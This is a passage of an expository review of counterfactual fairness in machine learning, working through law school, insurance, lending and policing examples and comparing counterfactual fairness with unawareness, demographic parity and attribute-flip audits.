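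For level 2 they assumed a background variable K, the student's knowledge. In the causal graph, arrows run from race, sex and K to each of the three marks, and no mark influences another. A student's expected GPA, for example, is

b + w₁K + w₂(race) + w₃(sex),

and actual GPAs vary around this value. The equation for first-year grades has a similar form, while the LSAT score follows a Poisson distribution, normally used for counts. K has the same distribution in every group. For level 3 they dropped K, regressed GPA and LSAT scores on race and sex, and predicted first-year grades from the residuals.

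They compared these two models with a full model, which used every input, and an unaware one. They trained all four on 80% of the students and tested them on the rest. The table gives each model's root mean squared error, which measures the typical distance between predicted and actual grades.

| Model | Predicts from | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | LSAT, GPA, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | LSAT and GPA | 0.894 |
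| Residuals (level 3) | What is left of LSAT and GPA after removing race and sex | 0.918 |
| Inferred knowledge (level 2) | K | 0.929 |

Compared with the unaware model, the error is 2.7% higher with residuals and 3.9% higher with inferred knowledge. These increases look small, but there was not much accuracy to lose because, as Silva notes, the signal in this dataset is relatively weak. Extra error is also an odd measure of what is lost, because if first-year grades are biased by race, as Kusner and colleagues believe, a model that removes the influence of race should match them less well. Part of the extra error would then come from leaving out that bias.

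They checked whether the full and unaware models were counterfactually fair. They took the graph with K as the true model of the world, estimated its weights from the data, and simulated students both with their actual race and sex and with one of these changed. They fitted the two models to the original and the altered students and compared the distributions of predicted grades, which would be the same if a model were counterfactually fair. The full model's predictions shifted whenever race changed. The unaware model's predictions shifted less, but it was still not counterfactually fair with respect to race. Changing sex made little difference to either model, because the estimated weights for men and women were almost the same (0.93 and 1.06 for GPA, and 1.1 for both on the LSAT).

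This check can reveal a failure but cannot establish success, since the two distributions can match even when some students gain and others lose. It also assumes that Kusner and colleagues' causal model is correct, and their method is bound to do well under that assumption. They reply that researchers normally test causal methods on simulations that obey the method's assumptions, to see how the method performs with limited data. They leave the question of robustness to wrong assumptions to research on approximate versions of the criterion. Their reply is a reasonable defence of the check as a demonstration, but the result is still not evidence about American law schools, because a different causal graph could change whether the unaware model passes on the same data.

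### The dispute over demographic parity

Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that building a counterfactually fair model achieves little more than equal distributions of predictions across groups, which a developer can get far more easily in other ways.

Rosenblatt and Witter first argue that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity. A counterfactually fair predictor uses background variables such as talent. If talent has the same distribution in every group, so does anything calculated from it. For the converse, they take any predictor that satisfies parity and treat its output as the background variable. The output has the same distribution in every group, as they require of a background variable. A new predictor that reports this variable would not change if the protected attribute A changed, so it is counterfactually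 fair. They acknowledge that they choose the causal model themselves.

Silva rejects the converse, that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness, because it relies on treating a number the analyst calculated as a trait the person would have kept in the other group. His counterexample is a predictor that reports how many standard deviations a person's score lies above their group's average. If scores are normally distributed, this predictor satisfies parity exactly. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on ρ, the correlation between the scores people would get in one group and the scores the same people would get in the other. If ρ = 1, someone one standard deviation above their group's average would also have been one standard deviation above average in the other group, so their prediction would have been the same. If ρ = 0.5, their prediction would probably have been lower,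 with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.87. Nobody observes both scores for the same person, so the data are the same for either value of ρ. Rosenblatt and Witter can always pick a causal model that makes a parity predictor counterfactually fair, but a critic can pick another that fits the data equally well and makes it unfair.

The inference from counterfactual fairness to parity is sounder, but it assumes that the background variables have the same distribution in every group. If a university's disadvantaged applicants are on average ten points more talented than the others, admitting people by talent is counterfactually fair but admits a larger share of the disadvantaged group. Parity can also fail if the predictor uses observed inputs that are correlated with A but are not its descendants, such as the mother's race.

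The 2017 paper had already addressed part of this question in an appendix. Under its second lemma, if the background variables are independent of A, a predictor built from them satisfies parity when two conditions hold. The inputs and A must determine the background variables exactly, and any observed inputs the predictor uses must be independent of A given the background variables. The entrance test meets both conditions, since U = S + 10A. Silva now concedes that the appendix confused the usual definition of parity with a less standard one.

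By that reasoning, a residual model should satisfy parity, but it did not when Rosenblatt and Witter reran the law school experiment on four groups defined by race and sex. They used the Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks everybody's predictions and compares the groups' average ranks. The inferred-knowledge model passed (p = 0.95), while the residual model failed (p = 6 × 10⁻¹⁵). It failed because regression makes the residuals average zero for each race and each sex but does not give them the same distribution, and the LSAT residuals in particular still differed between groups. So the additive equations were wrong for these data. Kusner and colleagues had pointed out that a failure of parity could refute such equations, and Silva adds that results from a misspecified model do not count against the definition.

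The rerun also included two shortcuts that need no causal model. One rescales each group's predictions to the overall average and spread. The other takes each person's percentile within their group and assigns the prediction at that percentile of the whole population. Both passed the parity test. Their errors were 0.919 and 0.921, compared with 0.936 for inferred knowledge, 0.908 for residuals and 0.881 for the full model. The shortcuts also keep people in the same order within their group, whereas the causal models changed the order of the 40 black men in Rosenblatt and Witter's sample. Rosenblatt and Witter consider stable rankings more trustworthy. Silva answers that models using different information are bound to rank people differently, and that the ranking the shortcuts preserve was only weakly related to the grades students later got.

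One of Silva's complaints is that Rosenblatt and Witter mislabel a model. They report an error of 0.933 for "Level 1", but the model they ran was the unaware one, with LSAT and GPA as inputs. They explain this choice by saying that inputs unaffected by race or sex are virtually non-existent. Silva calls level 1 and unawareness diametrically opposite, and he is right that the label misleads, because level 1 excludes every descendant of the protected attribute A, and both LSAT and GPA are descendants of A in the causal model in question. The poor parity result reported for "Level 1" therefore applies to fairness through unawareness.

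In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026) prove that a model is counterfactually fair exactly when its predictions have the same distribution in every group among people with the same value of the background variable. In their running example, that variable is ability, so male and female students of equal ability must get the same distribution of predicted grades. The proof assumes that ability is independent of group, that the observed features and the group together determine it exactly, and that group and ability affect the outcome only through those features. It also assumes that chance events are drawn again in the counterfactual world, so a student whom a noisy neighbour distracted from homework might not have had that neighbour.

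On these assumptions, parity at every level of ability implies overall parity, which supports half of Rosenblatt and Witter's claim. Overall parity does not guarantee parity at every level, because a predictor can underrate a group's most able members and overrate its least able while the overall distributions match. In a synthetic test by Generali Lince and colleagues, a method that enforced only overall parity achieved it but left a quarter of the original counterfactual unfairness.

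### The cost in accuracy

A counterfactually fair model inevitably loses some accuracy whenever the outcome depends on the protected attribute. *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions* (2024) gives a formula for the smallest possible loss, compared with the best predictor built without a fairness constraint. This minimum depends entirely on how strongly the protected attribute and the outcome are related in the causal model.

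The loss of accuracy also depends on the population in which the developer measures it. *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness* (2023) considers training data that misrepresent the population because of how people were selected, as when a firm has performance records only for the people it hired. If selection depended on the input variables, the counterfactually fair model is the most accurate one for the unbiased population, even if it is less accurate on the firm's own records. The same holds if selection depended on the outcome, provided each outcome is as common in the training data as in the unbiased population. No comparably simple condition covers errors in the recorded outcome, such as when arrests stand in for crimes, though this is often the bias that worries auditors most.

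Developers can also lose accuracy unnecessarily. A model that predicts only from inferred ability ignores everything else in a student's file. Generali Lince and colleagues preserve more accuracy by adjusting the predictions of an existing model. Suppose a woman's predicted grade is higher than those of 70% of women with the same ability. The method finds the 70th percentile of predicted grades for women and for men of that ability, say 60 and 66. It then gives her the average of the two, weighted by the size of each group, which is 63 if the groups are equally large. A man at the 70th percentile of his group also gets 63.

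On the law school data, restricted to black and white students, this raised the error by 5.4% over the unadjusted model and removed 99% of the measured unfairness. Predicting from inferred ability alone raised the error by 8.6%. These figures depend heavily on how the researchers estimated ability. When they replaced the causal model's estimates with a neural network's, their method raised the error by 0.2% but left 20% of the unfairness.

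The loss of accuracy can also be very large. In the synthetic data, ability raised the outcome in one group and lowered it in the other. The unadjusted model predicted the outcome almost perfectly, while the adjusted model's error was about 100 times as large.

A developer who will accept some unfairness can avoid much of the cost. Generali Lince and colleagues show that if the developer tolerates a fraction α of the original unfairness, the best predictor is the blend

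√α × (original prediction) + (1 − √α) × (fair prediction),

and the loss, measured in squared error, is (1 − √α)² times the loss from full fairness. With α = 0.25, the blend is half and half, and tolerating a quarter of the unfairness saves three-quarters of the cost. Data are a further expense. The squared error in estimating the fair predictor shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of records, so halving it takes about eight times as many, and they prove that no method can do better in general.

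### Policies that everyone could improve on

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, measure the cost in the results of decisions instead of prediction error, and their conclusion is much harsher. They imagine a college with a fixed number of places that cares about how many students graduate and about diversity. To the college, the value of admitting an applicant with recorded data x is

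u(x) = P(graduates if admitted | x) + λ × (1 if the applicant is in the target group, 0 otherwise).

People at the college may disagree about λ, the non-negative weight on diversity. A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if they all prefer another policy that meets the same limit on places.

In a simulation with 100,000 hypothetical applicants, race affected educational opportunities, which affected both preparation for college and test scores. The college saw only race and test score. The best counterfactually fair policy was a lottery in which every applicant had the same chance. If the college instead keeps each group's number of places but gives them to the highest scorers within each group, more students graduate. It can then increase diversity by moving a few places to the target group and still have more graduates than under the lottery.

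The lottery follows from the role of luck in test scores. Suppose that any applicant could have had any score in the other group. Under a counterfactually fair policy, the chance of admission for the applicant most likely to get in must equal the average of the chances attached to the scores this applicant might have had in the other group. None of those chances can be higher than the maximum, so their average can equal the maximum only if they all do. Everyone in the other group therefore has the maximum chance, and by the same reasoning in reverse, so does everyone in the applicant's own group. If the college also knew applicants' ages, and race had no effect on age, it could admit people by age, but it still couldn't use test scores.

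This generalizes the problem with FairLearning's last step. A person's prediction is a function of their recorded data, so under these conditions it cannot be exactly counterfactually fair unless everyone gets the same prediction.

Nilforoshan and colleagues also prove a broader result: for almost every possible population, any policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness or one of several related causal criteria is strongly Pareto dominated. That is, some other policy would be better for every stakeholder. "Almost every" is a technical term here, meaning that the exceptions are as rare as hitting an exact point with a randomly thrown dart. The result assumes that stakeholders agree on which applicants are worth admitting at all and on how to rank applicants within a group, and that each group can contain some applicants worth admitting. Under these conditions, a policy that is not dominated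 must set a cut-off for each group and admit the applicants above it, and such cut-offs would satisfy the fairness criterion only by coincidence.

The result does not hold if race changes everyone's score by the same amount, because cut-offs that differ by that amount are then counterfactually fair. In the entrance test, the university could require 65 from applicants with A = 0 and 55 from those with A = 1, which is the same as requiring a talent of 65 from everybody. The proof excludes such cases by assuming that a person's score in one group does not determine their score in the other. Level 3 assumes that it does, so the result does not apply if a developer accepts the level 3 assumptions. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider a uniform effect of race on test scores implausible, and the residual model's failure of the parity test on the LSAT data is a reason to agree with them.

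In the original paper, an optimal policy can sometimes satisfy one of the five causal criteria, counterfactual predictive parity, though not in the college example. This criterion requires only that equal shares of each group's rejected applicants would have graduated if admitted. Later work has sometimes overstated the finding. *Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) reports that none of the five criteria can produce a Pareto optimal policy.

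Silva, in an argument about other critics that also applies here, says that counterfactual fairness determines what information a prediction may use, and that anyone who expects it to deliver Pareto optimality too has "seriously misunderstood it". A college can predict grades fairly and then apply further rules when it makes offers, such as a minimum intake from some background. Separating the two steps is reasonable, but the theorem still holds because Nilforoshan and colleagues wrote about decisions. An applicant who gets in through a minimum intake for one group might not have got in as a member of another, so the offer is not counterfactually fair even if the prediction was.

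The choice of stakeholders is more open to challenge. Everyone in the model judges a policy by who graduates and who gets in. The formula for u(x) doesn't fit a person who thinks it wrong in itself to treat applicants differently because of their race or its effect on their scores. Such a person might prefer the lottery. The formula also takes graduation rates as given, although the same disadvantages that lower test scores may make it harder to graduate.

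Silva considers this last point the most serious problem for his own position. A business owner who faces prejudice from local customers may be more likely to default on a loan, however good the business plan. A counterfactually fair prediction ignores the effect of that prejudice, so if the lender relies on it and the business fails, the owner is left with the debt. Silva suggests a reality check to screen out extreme cases, and public or charitable funds to share the losses. For students, he proposes making it easier to transfer to a more suitable programme.

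Nilforoshan and colleagues would drop the fairness constraint and write the preference for diversity directly into the college's objective. The college would still need causal reasoning to estimate how each applicant would fare if admitted, and its administrators would have to agree on how many graduates they would give up for a more diverse class.

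## Which models pass one criterion and fail the other?

Under the causal model that Kusner and colleagues assumed for the law school data, the unaware model was not counterfactually fair, and the counterfactually fair models needed each student's race and sex. A model can therefore pass either criterion and fail the other. It can also pass both or fail both, and one small family of linear models includes examples of all four outcomes.

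In every example, A is 0 or 1 with equal probability, U is a background variable with mean 0 and variance 1 that is independent of A, and the only other input is

X = 2A + U.

The examples differ in the equation for the outcome Y. A positive counterfactual gap means a person's prediction would be higher with A = 1 than with A = 0.

### The red car

Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to like red cars. Members of one racial group also tend to like red cars, but they are no more aggressive than other drivers and have no more accidents. Let X be the redness of a driver's car, U the driver's aggression, and Y = 3U the driver's accident risk, measured from the average.

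Suppose the insurer uses only the car's colour. Least-squares regression gives X the weight Cov(X, Y) / Var(X). Race is unrelated to accidents, so the covariance comes entirely from U and equals 3. The variance of A is ¼, so the variance of X is 4 × ¼ + 1 = 2. The weight is therefore 1.5. Since X averages 1 and Y averages 0, the prediction is

Ŷ = 1.5X − 1.5.

Changing race (A) from 0 to 1 raises X by 2 and the prediction by 3. Drivers with average aggression have a true risk of 0, but the model predicts 1.5 for those in the group and −1.5 for those outside it. The model passes unawareness but fails counterfactual fairness, even though race has no effect on accidents.

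If the insurer also uses race, the regression can recover each driver's aggression, because U = X − 2A. The prediction becomes

Ŷ = 3X − 6A = 3(2A + U) − 6A = 3U.

Belonging to the group adds 2 to X, which adds 6 to the term 3X, and the term −6A subtracts 6. The gap is zero, so this model passes counterfactual fairness, but it fails unawareness because it uses A. Kusner and colleagues prove that the same is true of every linear model with this causal structure.

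A red car is weaker evidence of aggression if the driver belongs to a group that likes red cars anyway, so the price from a model without race is a compromise between groups. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives this unaware price as an average of the prices that an aware model would charge each group, weighted by the probability that a customer with those inputs belongs to that group. In the linear version, the regression replaces A with the best straight-line estimate from the car's colour, (X + 1)/4, which turns 3X − 6A into 1.5X − 1.5 again.

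The aware model treats drivers with identical cars differently. If X = 2, it predicts 0 for a driver in the group and 6 for one outside it. An attribute-flip test would detect this difference, but the two drivers also differ in aggressiveness, with U = 0 for the first and U = 2 for the second.

The cancellation also depends on race shifting everyone's X by the same amount. Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022), in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions*, describe a model that uses whether music students passed an earlier test to predict whether they will pass a final one. Men and women are equally talented and do equally well on the final test, but the earlier test fails 10% of highly talented women and no highly talented men. Without gender, the model's average prediction for women is four percentage points below its average for men. Adding gender removes this difference. Among people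 who failed the first test, it raises women's predicted chance from about 10% to 14% and lowers men's, because only women can have failed despite being highly talented. But the model with gender is not counterfactually fair, because a highly talented woman who failed the first test gets 14%, and as a man she would have passed it and got 91%.

### Models that pass both

A level 1 model, which uses only inputs that A does not influence, passes both criteria. In a hypothetical example from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021), a university predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race influences which high school students attend, and the school affects their education and later grades. Gender does not affect their school, education or grades.

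The model passes unawareness for race because it does not receive race as an input, but an accurate model will use the high school and so will not be counterfactually fair with respect to race. It fails unawareness for gender because it receives gender, but it can be counterfactually fair with respect to gender because accuracy does not require giving gender any weight. Everitt and colleagues recommend removing the high school. If the university also removes gender, the model passes both criteria for both attributes but has no information about the applicants.

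A model can also pass both criteria if A's influences on its inputs cancel out. Suppose an employer scores trainees by how much they improve between two tests, and worse schooling lowers one group's scores by ten points on each test. Either test score alone would fail counterfactual fairness, but the difference between them passes because the ten-point effects cancel. If worse schooling lowered scores by ten points on the first test and eight on the second, it would change the group's measured improvement by two points, and the model would fail counterfactual fairness.

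Ordinary training usually cancels only part of race's influence. Suppose the red-car insurer adds another input, X₂ = 2A + V, where V has variance 1 and is unrelated to everything else. X₂ is a proxy for race and contains no information about aggression. A regression that leaves out race now gives 2X − X₂ − 1. Belonging to the group adds 4 points through X and removes 2 through X₂, so the gap falls from 3 to 2. If V did not vary, X₂ would reveal race perfectly, and the regression would give 3X − 3X₂ = 3U, with no gap.

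A better proxy for race therefore makes this unaware model fairer. When Ceccon and colleagues added bias to recorded outcomes, better proxies made their model less fair because they let it reproduce the bias. In the red-car story, the outcomes are unbiased, and the model needs information about race to correct for a biased input.

### Policing

In another story from Kusner and colleagues, a city predicts arrests in order to decide where to send police. Let X measure how heavily the police patrol a person's neighbourhood. Because of historical segregation, members of one racial group tend to live where patrols are heavier. U stands for the social conditions and policing practices that influence both where people live and how likely the police are to arrest them. People of different races are equally likely to break the law, but heavier patrols produce more arrests:

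Y = 3U + X = 4U + 2A.

Race now affects the recorded outcome, by 2 points, through the neighbourhood. A regression on both inputs gives

Ŷ = 4X − 6A = 4U + 2A.

Living in a more heavily patrolled area adds 8 points to the term 4X for members of the group, and the term −6A removes only 6. The other 2 are in the arrest records, so a model that predicts the records accurately has to keep them. This model fails unawareness because it uses race, and it fails counterfactual fairness because it has a gap of 2. The full law school model failed both criteria for a similar reason, since it used race and sex to predict grades that race and sex were assumed to affect.

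Deleting race would let the city's model pass unawareness but make the gap two and a half times as large as before. The covariance of X and Y is now 4 × ¼ + 4 = 5, so the weight on X is 2.5 and the prediction is 2.5X − 1.5. Changing A adds 2 to X and therefore 5 to the prediction.

The city would have to give race more weight to make the model counterfactually fair. The model 4X − 8A equals 4U, so it has no gap. Ordinary training does not produce this model, because removing the 2 points that race adds to arrests makes the predictions less accurate. In the red-car example, the most accurate model is already counterfactually fair.

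The table gives an example for each combination of verdicts.

| | Counterfactually fair | Not counterfactually fair |
|---|---|---|
| Does not use A | Job score based on improvement between two tests, when group membership lowers both equally | Insurance premium based on car colour: 1.5X − 1.5 |
| Uses A | Insurance premium based on car colour and race: 3X − 6A | Arrest prediction based on neighbourhood and race: 4X − 6A |

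### When removing the attribute narrows the gap

So far, removing A has always made the gap larger. It can also make it smaller if A has a large effect on the outcome that does not pass through X. In a third story from Kusner and colleagues, a university predicts graduates' success from their academic record. Talent (U) improves both, and discrimination by gender affects both. Let A = 1 for men, who gain 2 points in their academic record and 10 in their careers:

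Y = 3U + 10A.

The model with gender is 3X + 4A, which equals 3U + 10A and has a gap of 10. Without gender, the covariance is 2 × 10 × ¼ + 3 = 8, so the weight on X is 4 and the model is 4X + 1, with a gap of 8. Both models fail counterfactual fairness, but the unaware one has the smaller gap because the academic record predicts gender only imperfectly.

The supplement to the 2017 paper gives general formulas for the aware models in the careers and policing stories, but the weights on U are wrong. With the numbers used here, the formulas give 2 instead of 4 for policing and −2 instead of 3 for careers. In both stories Y is a linear function of X and A, so the regression must reproduce Y exactly. The mistake does not change the verdicts, because the weights on A are correct.

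The next table varies the direct effect of gender and compares the results with the earlier stories.

| Story | Outcome | Model with A | Gap | Model without A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red car | 3U | 3X − 6A | 0 | 1.5X − 1.5 | 3 |
| Policing | 3U + X | 4X − 6A | 2 | 2.5X − 1.5 | 5 |
| Careers, direct effect of 10 | 3U + 10A | 3X + 4A | 10 | 4X + 1 | 8 |
| Careers, direct effect of 6 | 3U + 6A | 3X | 6 | 3X | 6 |
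| Careers, direct effect of −2 | 3U − 2A | 3X − 8A | −2 | X − 2 | 2 |

When the direct effect is 6, the two models are identical because 3U + 6A equals 3X. Gender then adds no information about careers beyond what the academic record already contains. Removing gender widens the gap if the effect is positive but smaller than 6, and narrows the gap if the effect is larger than 6.

With a direct effect of −2, men have slightly worse careers than equally talented women, but the unaware model predicts better careers for the men because it relies on academic records that overstate their talent.

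One formula covers all these cases. Let κ be the total effect of U on the outcome and τ the total effect of A, through every path, so that Y = κU + τA. The model with A has a gap of τ. The model without A has a gap of

κ + τ/2,

which is halfway between τ and 2κ. The quantity 2κ is the difference in outcomes one would expect if the 2 points that A adds to X were a real difference in U. The unaware model's gap lies exactly halfway because A accounts for half the variance of X. If A accounted for less, the gap would be closer to 2κ.

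The formula also describes the remedy from the earlier lending example, in which a developer trains a model with A and then scores everyone as if A had the same value. That model's gap is 2κ, which is 6 in both the red-car story and the careers story with a direct effect of 10. In the red-car story, this is twice the gap from leaving race out, but in the careers story it is smaller than the gap from either alternative. The remedy keeps the model from using an input as a proxy for the protected attribute, but it does not remove the attribute's effect on that input.

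Even when removing the protected attribute narrows the gap between groups, it can shift the penalty to other people, as in the lending example. Ashurst and colleagues imagine human reviewers of job applications who value degrees in mathematics and statistics equally, at 5 points, but add a point for men and subtract one for women. Men make up 80% of the mathematicians and 20% of the statisticians. A model trained on these scores with gender as an input gives men 6 and women 4. Without gender, it gives mathematicians 5.6 and statisticians 4.4. The average difference between men and women falls from 2 to 0.72, but a man with a statistics degree drops from 6 to 4.4, below the 5 points his degree is worth.

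### What decides the verdicts

If A influences none of the model's other inputs, changing a person's group changes nothing else in their file. A model is then counterfactually fair only if its output does not respond to A. The two criteria therefore agree on all models except those that take A as an input and ignore it. Those models are counterfactually fair but fail unawareness.

When the protected attribute A influences another input, a model can pass one criterion and fail the other. A model that uses that input but not A passes unawareness, but fails counterfactual fairness unless A's influences on its output cancel out. A model that also uses A fails unawareness, and it fails counterfactual fairness too unless its use of A exactly offsets A's influence through the other inputs.

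In the linear family, an accurate model that uses A as an input passes counterfactual fairness only if A has no total effect on Y. Ashurst and colleagues prove more generally that if A is an input and the model predicts the expected outcome as accurately as possible, the difference between the groups' average predictions equals the difference between their average recorded outcomes. Such a model reproduces any disparity in the records without adding to it.

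Removing A makes no difference to an accurate model if A adds no information about the outcome beyond the other inputs. Ashurst and colleagues give the example of a hiring test that 51% of mathematicians and 49% of statisticians pass, regardless of gender. If a model uses applicants' degrees, adding their gender doesn't improve its predictions. However, if gender influences the choice of degree, the model fails counterfactual fairness with or without gender as an input. The failure looks minor when the model outputs probabilities of 51% and 49%. But if the employer accepts everyone more likely than not to pass, it accepts all the mathematicians and none of the statisticians. With the same 80–20 split in degrees, that is 80% of men and 20% of women.

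Whether a model passes counterfactual fairness depends on the direction of causation as well as on correlations. In an example from Lindholm and colleagues, the expected insurance claim depends only on an input X₁, which the protected attribute does not cause. The two are correlated only because of the company's mix of customers. The accurate price is X₁ whether or not the model uses the protected attribute, and a model that leaves the attribute out passes both criteria. If the attribute did cause X₁, the company's data could be exactly the same, but the price would fail counterfactual fairness.

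*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) reports that simulated premiums calculated without gender still discriminate indirectly because smoking is related to gender. These premiums fail counterfactual fairness only if gender influences smoking.

Everitt and colleagues provide a test that uses only the graph. An auditor removes any input that could not improve the model's predictions given the other inputs, then looks for a path of arrows from A to the prediction. If no path remains, at least one of the most accurate models is counterfactually fair, whatever the equations are. If a path remains, there are some equations for which all of the most accurate models are unfair, but the graph does not show whether the actual equations are among them. In the red-car story, for example, a path remains when the insurer uses race, yet the most accurate model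 is fair.

### Insurers and lenders

Published studies of real customers usually compare models with and without the protected attribute, which shows which models satisfy unawareness but provides less evidence about counterfactual fairness. Côté, Côté and Charpentier (2026), in *A Scalable Toolbox for Exposing Indirect Discrimination in Insurance Rates*, calculated premiums for about 768,000 vehicles in Québec. They treated credit score, grouped into high and low, as the protected attribute because of its links to income and race. They measured the gap between the two groups' premiums with the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the average amount by which one group's premiums would have to change to match the other's.

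| How the insurer sets the premium | Distance between the groups |
|---|---|
| Uses credit group to predict claims | $117 |
| Leaves credit group out | $63 |
| Trains with credit group, then averages over both groups | $50 |
| Uses credit group to equalise the premiums | $1 |

Removing the credit group nearly halved the distance, as in the careers story with a large direct effect, and the result again lay between the other two approaches. But the effect on individual customers varied widely around the average. Compared with the averaged premium, leaving out the credit group would give most policyholders a modest discount and overcharge a vulnerable minority by 15% to 30%.

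Only the last approach came close to equal premiums, and it requires the credit group to set each price. A fifth premium, designed to imitate it without the credit group, still left a distance of $50. This is what we would expect if fair predictions require the protected attribute, but the distances are not counterfactual gaps. The most important input was years of driving experience, which is strongly correlated with credit score. A poor credit score does not make someone a less experienced driver, so a premium based on experience could differ greatly between the groups and still be counterfactually fair with respect to credit.

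*Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (Boonen, Fan and Quan, 2025) reports a reversal like the one in the last careers example, using data on 100,000 motor policies. The model charged men more on average when gender was an input, but without gender it relied more on age and charged women more. An auditor who looked only at the unaware model's premiums would have been wrong about which gender had higher predicted claims.

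Boonen and colleagues also scored their models for counterfactual fairness, but their method would reverse the verdicts on the red-car models. They grouped customers with similar inputs and compared men's and women's premiums within each group. By this measure, 1.5X − 1.5 would look nearly perfect, because it charges drivers with the same car the same amount, while 3X − 6A would appear to have a gap of 6. A model that predicted from residuals, as in Kusner and colleagues' level 3, scored badly. Boonen and colleagues call this counterintuitive and attribute it to grouping customers by their original inputs when the model uses adjusted ones. But if gender influences the inputs, a counterfactually fair model has to treat men and women with the same original inputs differently, so the score is closer to a test of unawareness.

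Leaving race and gender out of a lending model can have different effects for each attribute. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited an American online lender whose automated system used neither. Loans to women earned the lender 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, while loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers earned between 8.3% and 8.8%. These differences suggest that the lender charged women too much for their risk and Black borrowers too little.

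The lender withheld its risk score, so Coots and colleagues trained a substitute model on the same inputs, using 79,251 loans from 2019. This model overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Adding race and gender, estimated from names and other data, corrected both errors. The change would also have raised the approval rate for women by 1.5 percentage points and lowered it for Black applicants by 3 points.

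The lender's system passes unawareness for both gender and race. For women, leaving gender out resembles the red-car story, in which the unaware model overestimates one group's risk. For Black borrowers, leaving race out resembles the careers story, in which the unaware model captures only part of a real difference in recorded outcomes. If discrimination in jobs or housing caused some of that difference, the more accurate model, which uses race, would pass its effects on to Black borrowers more fully. Whether either version is counterfactually fair depends on how much race and gender influence income, credit history and the lender's other inputs, which the loan records do not show.

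## What does an audit learn by changing only the protected attribute?

In an attribute-flip test, an auditor submits the same application to a model twice, for example once with the applicant recorded as a man and once as a woman, and compares the results. If the input is a table, the auditor changes only the protected attribute's column. If the input is text, the auditor changes something that signals group membership, such as the name or pronouns in a résumé. The auditor must be able to query the model but needs no causal model, training data or inside knowledge of the system, so the test suits outside researchers. It shows whether a system responds to the protected attribute itself, but it is not a reliable test of counterfactual fairness.

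### Audit studies of people

The method comes from research on human decision-makers. *Auditing and Validating Fairness and Ethics in Machine Learning Systems* (Sariola, 2025) traces audit studies to the civil rights era. In a fair-housing audit, two testers who match in everything but race approach the same landlord. To study employers, researchers usually send fictitious applications and count the callbacks.

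*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) summarises two well-known American studies of race and hiring. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago, and reported that applications with distinctively white names got 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 companies, and reported a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

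Researchers in these studies choose the names, so race has no influence on the rest of the application. If callbacks differ by more than chance, employers must be reacting to the names. Kusner and colleagues describe such an experiment as an intervention on one aspect of race, "race perception". A real applicant's race may also have affected which school they went to and which jobs they got, but the experiment cannot measure those effects because its applicants are fictitious.

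### What the test measures

An attribute-flip test compares the model's outputs f(x, 1) and f(x, 0). If they are equal for every x, the model behaves like an unaware one. A test of counterfactual fairness would also replace x with the inputs the same person would have had in the other group. *Fair Enough?* (2023) points out that in the Berkeley admissions example, changing an applicant's gender while keeping the department fixed measures only the direct effect of gender, not its effect through the choice of department.

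In the red-car example, a driver in the group that likes red cars (A = 1) has a car with redness X = 2. An auditor changes A to 0 and keeps X at 2. The unaware model, 1.5X − 1.5, predicts 1.5 both times, so it passes. The model that uses race, 3X − 6A, predicts 0 when A = 1 and 6 when A = 0, so it fails.

The attribute-flip test therefore passes the counterfactually unfair model and fails the fair one. The altered record keeps the car equally red, so it describes a more aggressive driver rather than the same driver outside the group.

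In these linear examples, suppose a model gives X the weight w and A the weight v. Changing only A in the record, from 0 to 1, changes the prediction by v. The counterfactual gap is v + 2w, because belonging to the group also adds 2 to X.

| Model | Change in the attribute-flip test | Counterfactual gap |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents, without race: 1.5X − 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Accidents, with race: 3X − 6A | −6 | 0 |
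| Arrests, with race: 4X − 6A | −6 | 2 |
| Careers, with gender: 3X + 4A | 4 | 10 |

For arrests, the attribute-flip test gets even the direction of the effect wrong. It suggests that the model favours the heavily policed group by 6 points, but members of that group get predictions 2 points higher than they would have had outside it.

The attribute-flip test can also detect discrimination that counterfactual fairness misses. In an example from *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022), female employees perform better than they would have as men, but their employer pays women less for the same performance. The two effects cancel, so each woman earns what she would have earned as a man, which makes her pay counterfactually fair. Changing the recorded sex while holding performance fixed would expose the lower rate of pay.

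### Two meanings of "counterfactual fairness"

Many people use "counterfactual fairness" to mean passing an attribute-flip test. For example, Google's *Fairness*, a module of its machine learning course, defines the term as giving the same prediction to two examples that are identical except for a sensitive attribute. In its illustration, a university knows the demographic group of only six of its 100 applicants. Two applicants from different groups are otherwise identical, and the model rejects both, which the module calls counterfactual fairness for that pair.

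These two applicants are different people, whereas the 2017 definition compares each applicant with the same applicant in the other group. The module does not mention the causal model this comparison requires, and it recommends the metric for datasets where most demographic information is missing.

Research papers do this too, sometimes while citing Kusner and colleagues. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) reproduces their 2017 formula, then applies it to pairs of prompts that differ only in demographic wording. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) cites the 2017 paper for a design that changes only the user's stated age, gender and nationality in the prompt. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) defines counterfactual fairness as unchanged output for inputs that differ only in the sensitive attribute.

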